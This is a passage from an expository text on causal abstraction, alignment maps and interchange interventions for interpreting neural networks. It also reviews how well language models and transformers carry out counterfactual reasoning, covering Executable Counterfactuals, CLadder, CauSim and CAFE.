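| Base, with neuron 1 copied from the source | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The network also gives 12, which neither original run produced. One match could be a coincidence, so we repeat the test on other pairs of inputs.

Networks often spread a quantity over several neurons. Suppose a second network has $h_1 = x + y + 2z$, $h_2 = 2(x + y) - z$ and an output of $0.6h_1 + 0.2h_2$. The output also equals $x + y + z$, but neither neuron's activation equals $x + y$. Copying $h_1$ from the source run into the base run gives 13.2 instead of 12. To copy $x + y$, we first convert the activations to new coordinates, $(h_1 + 2h_2)/5 = x + y$ and $(2h_1 - h_2)/5 = z$. We then take $x + y = 9$ from the source run and $z = 3$ from the base run, and convert back to $h_1$ and $h_2$.

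| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Base, with $h_1$ copied | 21 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Base, with $x + y$ copied | 15 | 15 | 12 |

This conversion is called an alignment map. Researchers don't know the right map for a real network in advance, so they learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. They freeze the network and adjust an invertible map until the copied values lead to the outputs the readable model predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new tests in which the network gives the predicted output.

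### Causal abstraction

A readable model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on matched parts always have matching results. For the intermediate sum $S$ and its location $L$ in the network, this means

$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all inputs } a \text{ and } a'.$$

The left side is the network's output on $a$ when we swap in the activation at $L$ from a run on $a'$, and the right side is the readable model's output after the same swap.

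A single interpretable variable may correspond to a group of neurons, and many different activations of that group may correspond to one value of the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network with four binary inputs that checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. One pair of neurons computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and $\max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$. The two activations are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so the pair represents a single yes-or-no variable.

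The matching has to specify these groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions even when we don't know where the network represents each readable variable.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues also tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined "every", "some" and "no" with negation and adjectives. A classifier built on the language model BERT was right on 88.5% of the test examples, and an LSTM, an older type of network, was right on 46.3%. The readable models compared matching phrases in the two sentences, such as their objects, and then combined the results.

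For each phrase and each candidate location, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair gave matching results. For almost every phrase, BERT matched the readable model on a substantial set of examples, but not on all 1,000. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. Choosing the set after seeing the results favours the hypothesis, so the difference between the networks is better evidence than the size of either set.

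The experiment also showed why interventions are better than probes, which are classifiers trained to read a quantity from the activations. Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that it affected the answer in the right way at only a few.

### The objection from complex maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. Their theorem has five conditions:

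- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The proof uses the map as a kind of lookup table, so it doesn't depend on how the network solves the task. Because each input has its own activations, the map can assign each input any code we choose. Swapping parts of two codes makes a new code, and we can define the map so that it converts this code into activations that make the later layers produce the required output.

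The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task at all. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The readable model had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the two names appear. With a complex map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, and exceeded 80% on a small untrained network for checking equality. In the trained version of that small network, linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with complex maps.

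So a high score may reflect the map's abilities instead of the network's. This resembles the problem of non-identifiable counterfactuals in earlier sections, but here we know the SCM exactly, and the ambiguity is in how we translate it.

### Can we restrict the maps?

One reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested the complex maps on new sentences, the maps worked with names seen in training but failed with new names, so an ordinary test set was too easy. If a network tracks the order of the names, the map should work whatever the names are.

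Philosophers had met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out an algorithm. An early answer was that some mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's is enough, but many concluded from "triviality arguments" that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose causal abstraction as a stricter account, and argue that which mappings to allow is best explored through generalisation and prediction. This seems the right direction, but it leaves open how much generalisation is enough.

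Another reply is to allow only simple maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives some support for this, because the accuracy of linear maps on the largest language model tested rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. But simple maps may miss quantities that the network encodes in a more complicated way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't magnify activations, and notes that the alignment isn't unique even for a given network and readable model.

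*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a third network for the adding task has $x + y + z$ in its first neuron and $x + y - z$ in its second, and outputs the value of the first. The second neuron has no effect. Half the sum of the two neurons is $x + y$, and half their difference is $z$. If we copy the half-sum from the source run and keep the half-difference from the base run, the first neuron becomes $9 + 3 = 12$. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, although the network adds all three numbers in one step. If the second neuron held $y + z - x$ instead, the same method would indicate that the network adds the last two numbers first.

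Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Makelov and others described a similar effect in 2024 and called it an illusion, because it uses directions that don't affect the output. Wu and others replied that using such a direction isn't wrong in itself. The first adding network supports their reply. Its output depends only on the sum of its two neurons, so copying $x + y$ also changes the difference between the neurons, which doesn't affect the output. Apart from scale, that network and the one with the idle neuron differ only by a rotation of the coordinates, so a test that allows any rotation can't distinguish them.

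In *Parasite Features*, the title term refers only to cases where the map links two directions that are causally unrelated in the network. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can link them if the groups are compact enough and far enough apart. In English, the gender of a subject doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. Yet in the language model Pythia-1b, using a learned map to copy "gender" from a sentence about a woman into one about a man shifted the prediction from "is" towards "are". The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

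No researcher would propose that rule, but the second example is a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might carry a one, as people do. If so, copying "no carry" from $18 + 11$ into $27 + 64$ should lower the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could produce this effect, though rotations couldn't. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. The same carry signal could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

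They acknowledge that networks can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions. The model may also represent the carry in some other way. But successful swaps alone don't show that it carries a one. Checking whether the model needs the supposed variable, as they did, is a sensible second test.

### Activations that no input produces

In the second adding network, copying $h_1$ alone gave activations of 21 and 3. These correspond to $x + y = 5.4$ and $z = 7.8$, which no whole numbers produce. The output of 13.2 is what the network would have given with those activations, but it doesn't show how the network handles any whole-number input. Copying $x + y$ instead gave activations of 15 and 15, which do occur on whole-number inputs such as (4, 5, 3).

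In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produced unnatural activations. They also mention published experiments that multiplied activations by up to 15.

Such departures are harmless to many claims if the later layers don't depend on them. To show how they can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three neurons is positive. Real inputs from class A activate the first or the second neuron, and no real input activates the third. A researcher takes the average difference between the activations of classes A and B in the previous layer and adds it to the activations of a class B input. The network's answer changes to A, but for one of the two class B inputs,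 it changes only because the third neuron becomes active. The result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, but the effect runs through a neuron that the network never uses to recognise real inputs from that class.

A change to the activations can also seem harmless in one context and alter the answer in another. Testing every context is impossible, so the paper recommends testing the intervention in several and reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones.

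A partial remedy is to penalise the alignment map when the altered activations are far from the average of natural activations with the same values of the readable variables. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Interchange accuracy hardly reflected this change, rising only from 0.997 without the penalty to 0.999 with it. Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. However, a small distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, since even a small change can activate a normally inactive neuron.

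### The network and the world

Even a perfect alignment would describe only the network. Overwriting an activation is an action on a computer and may not correspond to anything we could do to a patient.

Suppose we train a network on the doctors' records from the first section's drug model to predict survival, using only whether the patient took the drug as input. If the network fits these records well, copying the activations that represent the drug from a treated patient's run into an untreated patient's run raises the predicted chance of survival from 32% to 74%. This is the exact effect of the change on the network's prediction, but giving the drug to everyone would lower survival.

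## Can a neural network carry out the three steps itself?

In most of the methods described so far, people arranged the abduction, action and prediction, and neural networks supplied some of the mechanisms. One could also give a network the question and let it work out the answer. The difficulty depends on what else the network receives. If the prompt contains the SCM, the answer can be computed from it. If the network gets only data, it also needs assumptions, because several SCMs may fit the data.

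### Programs with a hidden number

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, test language models on short Python programs. Each program has an input $x$ and one or more hidden numbers, which play the part of the noise. In one of them, the hidden number $r$ is a whole number from 2 to 8, and the program works like this:

- If $x$ is 15 or less, return $r - x$.
- If $x$ is above 15 and $r$ is below 5, return $x + r$.
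- If $x$ is above 15 and $r$ is 5 or more, return $r \times x$.

Suppose the program returned −4 for $x = 10$. What would it have returned for $x = 20$? Abduction gives $r - 10 = -4$, so $r = 6$, and the answer is $6 \times 20 = 120$. Each counterfactual question is paired with an interventional one in which the prompt includes the hidden number $r$, so the model can skip abduction and work through the program with the new input.

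Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning did not require models to infer any noise. Asking for 27 + 62 in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, changes a premise but involves no noise.

Several hidden numbers can fit the same output. If the program above returned only the remainder after division by 3, an output of 2 for $x = 10$ would fit both $r = 3$ and $r = 6$, so the output for $x = 20$ could have been 2 or 0. A model has to list all the possible answers to get full marks.

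In 2025, leading models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on their twins. On the counterfactual questions, o4-mini got full marks for 76% of the short programs, 74% of those with a loop, and 42% of those with three hidden numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet got full marks for 61%, 47% and 59%, respectively.

Word problems showed a similar gap. GPT-4o solved 93% of them when the prompt gave the hidden quantity and 69% when it didn't. At least one of these problems doesn't require abduction, though. Six catering trays at \$68 each, with 14% off and an unstated fee per tray, cost \$353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so one can multiply the total by 11/6 to get \$648.78 without working out that the fee is 50 cents.

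### Where the models went wrong

Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to abduction. They found three patterns in the models' written reasoning: trying every possible hidden number, assuming an arbitrary one, and splitting the problem into needless cases. They also had o4-mini rate each solution's plan and calculations from 1 to 5. Larger versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, scored higher than smaller ones for calculation but not for planning.

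The ratings are harder to interpret than the accuracy figures, because a solution that starts by trying every possible hidden number gets the lowest score for planning, even though that is a legitimate way to do abduction and sometimes the obvious one. For example, one of the test programs runs a loop $x$ times and returned 36 for $x = 10$. The easiest way to find the hidden number $r$ is to run the loop with different values of $r$ until one fits. Only $r = 9$ does, and the output for $x = 8$ would then have been 23. Assuming an arbitrary number, however, is a failure because it ignores the evidence.

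Some of the gap also comes from incomplete lists of answers. On the short programs, o4-mini's score rises from 76% to 91% when partly correct lists get credit.

The prompts also told the models not to run any code, so the scores measure unaided reasoning. A model allowed to run code could do much better on the same questions, because it could write a few lines that try every hidden number and keep the ones that fit.

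### Two ways of training

Vashishtha and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on short programs with if-else conditions. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the worked solutions of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was exactly right. The table shows the share of questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered fully correctly.

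| Test programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped most on programs like those in training. It reduced accuracy on loops and word problems, while reinforcement learning improved both. But 8.1% on loops is still very low, and the model that wrote the worked solutions got 63.1%. Vashishtha and colleagues found that the models trained by reinforcement learning often produced the right plan but then made arithmetic mistakes. Reinforcement learning wasn't always better than supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 44.4% on familiar programs after supervised fine-tuning and only 20.2% after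 reinforcement learning.

### High scores on an older benchmark

Newer models do much better than older ones on CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions from all three layers of the causal hierarchy. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on it, but also shows that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning.

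Many of CLadder's questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities in the question almost always gives the right answer. In the drug example from the first section, the same comparison would give the wrong answer, because treated patients survive more often even though the drug reduces survival on average. A random forest, a simple statistical model, answered 87% of CLadder's questions correctly from surface features of the text.

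Clarke and colleagues then removed the causal graph and the background conditions, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data, though the developers don't publish those data. Fine-tuning four open models on 2,000 CLadder questions raised their accuracy from 52–64% to over 80%.

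Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer set of questions with similar wording. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 49–52% when prompted for a one-word answer. Such prompts discourage models from writing out their reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

Models can't answer open-ended questions by guessing yes or no, but there is usually no computed answer to check their responses against. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored far below perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences.

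### Models that write their own exercises

A program can compute the answer to any question about a known SCM, so the number of exercises is limited only by the number of SCMs. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) has language models write SCMs as Python programs, one variable at a time. At each step, the language model plans where the new variable belongs, using only a summary of the SCM so far. It then writes the new variable's mechanism and revises the mechanisms that the variable affects. A check follows before the next variable is added. As the SCMs grew, the success rates of GPT-5 and a small Qwen model fell faster when they wrote the whole SCM at once than when they added one variable at a time.

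The same method can turn existing knowledge into an SCM. The table shows how many of 100 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B passed all the checks and matched the causal structure of a reference SCM. GPT-5 wrote the reference SCMs, and the researchers checked them by hand.

| Source | One variable at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke severity scale, in words | 52 | 20 |
| "Asia" Bayesian network | 84 | 69 |
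| "Cancer" Bayesian network | 74 | 51 |

A matching structure doesn't guarantee the right counterfactuals for the two Bayesian networks, because a table of probabilities fits several functions with noise.

To answer a counterfactual question, the program tries possible scenarios up to a fixed limit, keeps those that reproduce the observation, and runs the changed SCM on each. Astorga and colleagues accept any member of the resulting set of outcomes, whereas Vashishtha and colleagues give full marks only for the whole set. But a model has to predict every endogenous variable, so guessing one correctly isn't enough.

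Qwen2.5-3B was trained on SCMs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names, so it couldn't rely on medical or other knowledge. The model attempted each question, and the program kept only the correct solutions for fine-tuning. Training began with SCMs of two variables and moved up to eight, while the test SCMs had up to ten variables.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
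| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The trained model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the kind of SCM it was trained on. On SCMs with medical names it improved less, and a newer model of similar size did better without this training. So part of what it learned seems to have been specific to the training problems.

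Even so, the training also helped with SCMs described in ordinary language, and it worked best when the model trained on code first and then on descriptions. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from training on SCMs it wrote as on SCMs written by GPT-5. Astorga and colleagues warn that such improvements don't prove that a model has learned rules that hold everywhere. They worked mainly with deterministic mechanisms and discrete values, and always gave the model the SCM.

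Someone who wants an answer about a real case may do better to have the language model write the SCM and let a computer run it. The difficult part is then getting the SCM right. A small model can't yet do this reliably, even when the source states all the rules, as the success rate of 52 out of 100 on the stroke scale shows.

### A small transformer with SCMs inside

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, study a network that never sees the equations. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on text in a simple invented language about SCMs with four variables:

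$$V_j := U_j + w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} V_i$$

Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible SCMs. The noise is normally distributed, and each SCM has a four-letter name.

The text contained two kinds of statement. Data statements named an SCM, set at most two of its four variables to chosen values, and listed one random sample of all four. Inference statements gave one or two observations and up to two interventions, then the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the network saw only data statements.

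When the network then answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 SCMs, its average error in the mean was 0.016. Always guessing the overall average would have given an error of 2.237. The network's error on the other SCMs was 0.017, so it did just as well on the 1,000 without having seen any counterfactual answers about them. It must have learned their weights from the data statements and combined them with a general method learned from the other SCMs.

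To see how, Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear decoders to read the weights from the network's activations after the four-letter name. A random guess would be right a third of the time. In the seventh of the twelve layers, the decoders identified the constant in the first variable's equation every time, but the one in the last variable's equation only half the time.

They then changed the activations in one example until the decoder read a weight of 1 instead of 0 for the effect of the first variable on the second. The network's answers changed to those of an SCM with the new weight. This suggests that the network uses the information the decoder reads to compute its answers, which a decoder alone can't show. But they made the change in the third layer, where that decoder was right only 40% of the time, and one example can't show how often such changes work.

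Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that a network may learn passively from text that describes interventions, as a lot of ordinary writing does. Their experiment supports this reply, but it doesn't show that a network can learn counterfactuals from observations or experiments alone, because the training text included correct counterfactual answers for 58,049 SCMs.

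Those answers supplied an assumption that the data statements couldn't. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, reversing its sign for some settings of a variable's parents would change the counterfactual answers but not the distribution of the data statements. A network trained on worlds altered this way would learn the changed answers, and we couldn't tell from the data statements which network was right about the real world.

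### Averaging over causal graphs

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network can answer questions only about the SCMs named in its training text. *CAFE*, cited earlier for its identifiability result, describes a transformer that predicts counterfactual outcomes for new tables of data. Like the tabular models trained on random SCMs, it receives a whole table and makes its prediction without further training.

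The training program draws a random acyclic graph with 3 to 64 variables and uses small random neural networks as mechanisms. It picks one variable as the treatment and another as the outcome. For each of 2,000 individuals, it runs the SCM twice on the same noise, once unchanged and once with the treatment set to a new value. The transformer receives a table of ordinary observations, one individual's complete record, and the new treatment value, and learns to predict the outcome in the second run.

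The theory assumes that the table contains all the variables in the SCM and that their noise is independent and additive. Abduction is then a subtraction, as it was for Joe. Under some further technical conditions, each graph that fits the data gives one answer, but different graphs may give different answers. The ideal prediction averages over them:

$$P(y \mid v, t, D) = \sum_G P(G \mid v, D)\, P(y \mid v, t, G, D)$$

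Here $D$ is the table, $v$ the individual's record, $t$ the new treatment value and $G$ a causal graph. Computing this sum directly is impractical because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables. The transformer learns to approximate the sum in a single pass.

In the paper's example, three normal variables, $T$, $X$ and $Y$, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The variables can come in any of six causal orders, with each variable affecting all the later ones, and all six orders fit the data perfectly. The counterfactual question is what $Y$ would have been with $T = -1$ for someone who has $T = 1$ and $Y = 1$.

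| Causal order | Effect on $Y$ of raising $T$ by 1 | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ before $T$ (three orders) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $T$ first (two orders) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $X$, then $T$, then $Y$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

These answers average about 0.56, which none of the six SCMs predicts, so reporting the whole distribution is more useful than reporting the average.

The transformer's error in the average was 0.46 with 50 rows of data and 0.09 with 1,000 rows. Two older methods that also handle several graphs had errors of 0.14 and 0.24 with 1,000 rows. DECI, which had the larger error, put 93% of its probability on two graphs that can't produce the observed correlations.

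More rows help the transformer estimate the correlations, but they can't provide evidence for any of the six orders over the others. The probabilities in the table come from the training program, which drew every order equally often. If we knew that $T$ came before $Y$, the first answer would be ruled out, and the last two would have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

### Errors against rival methods

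Each of seven artificial data sets determines its graph in principle, so each question has one correct answer. None of the methods received the graph. The table gives the root mean squared errors, with the best of seven rival methods chosen separately for each data set.

| Data set | Predicting no change | Best rival | *CAFE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear collider | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Linear fork | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
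| Nonlinear fork | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large backdoor | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Weak arrows | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Nonlinear Simpson | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Product Simpson | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

The transformer had the smallest error on six of the seven. On the last two, it was still not much better than predicting no change, so a method may not be able to find the correct answer from 2,000 rows even when there is only one in principle. Some of the other methods normally start from a known graph or causal order and might have done better with one.

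The paper also shows how much abduction contributes. One rival network predicts the average outcome for people with given characteristics and treatment. Using this average as the counterfactual prediction for the linear collider's common effect gave an error of 0.58. Adding the difference between the person's actual outcome and the network's prediction of that outcome reduced the error to 0.04. This correction recovers the additive noise exactly if the network's averages are right, the other variables precede the treatment, and the outcome doesn't cause the treatment.

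### When the training worlds are wrong

These results are consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The transformer learned from counterfactual outcomes, but they came from artificial worlds, and its answers about a new table are right only if the table comes from a world of the same kind. The assumptions built into the training program therefore replace the explicit causal graph or monotonicity assumption used in earlier sections.

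*CAFE* tests this by training a second transformer of the same design on a narrower range of worlds, in which the treatment always affects the outcome and every other variable precedes the treatment. The table compares the two transformers' errors.

| True relation between treatment and outcome | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects outcome (large backdoor) | 0.15 | 0.13 |
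| Both affect a third variable (linear collider) | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Outcome affects treatment (nonlinear fork) | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Outcome affects treatment (linear fork) | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The narrow assumptions helped slightly when they were true. In the other three cases, changing the treatment would not have changed the outcome, but the second transformer predicted that it would. In its training worlds the treatment always affected the outcome, so it was never trained to attribute the association to anything else.

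The broadly trained transformer also did well on some data that violate its assumptions. In a simulated factory with 104 unobserved variables, it had to predict whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force. It was right 98% of the time for one force and 100% for another. Always predicting no change was right about 93% of the time for the first force and at most 12% for the second. In a model of Tuscan grape harvests, the transformer's average error for sugar content was 2.0%, compared with 2.5% for the best competing method. However, the true answers for the grapes came from a fitted Bayesian network, so they also depend on a choice about how to carry over the noise.

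Other violations would make its answers wrong, however much data it had. In the earlier example where healthier patients were more likely to choose the treatment, an additive noise model that leaves out health overstates the treatment's effect. If the table doesn't include health, adding rows reduces the uncertainty in that estimate but doesn't correct it.

The predicted distribution doesn't reflect the risk of such errors, because it covers only the kinds of SCM that the training program can draw. In Tan and colleagues' example, changing $X$ from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of $Y$, but the data look as if $X$ had no effect. An ideally trained transformer with enough data would assign almost all the probability to $Y$ keeping its original value.
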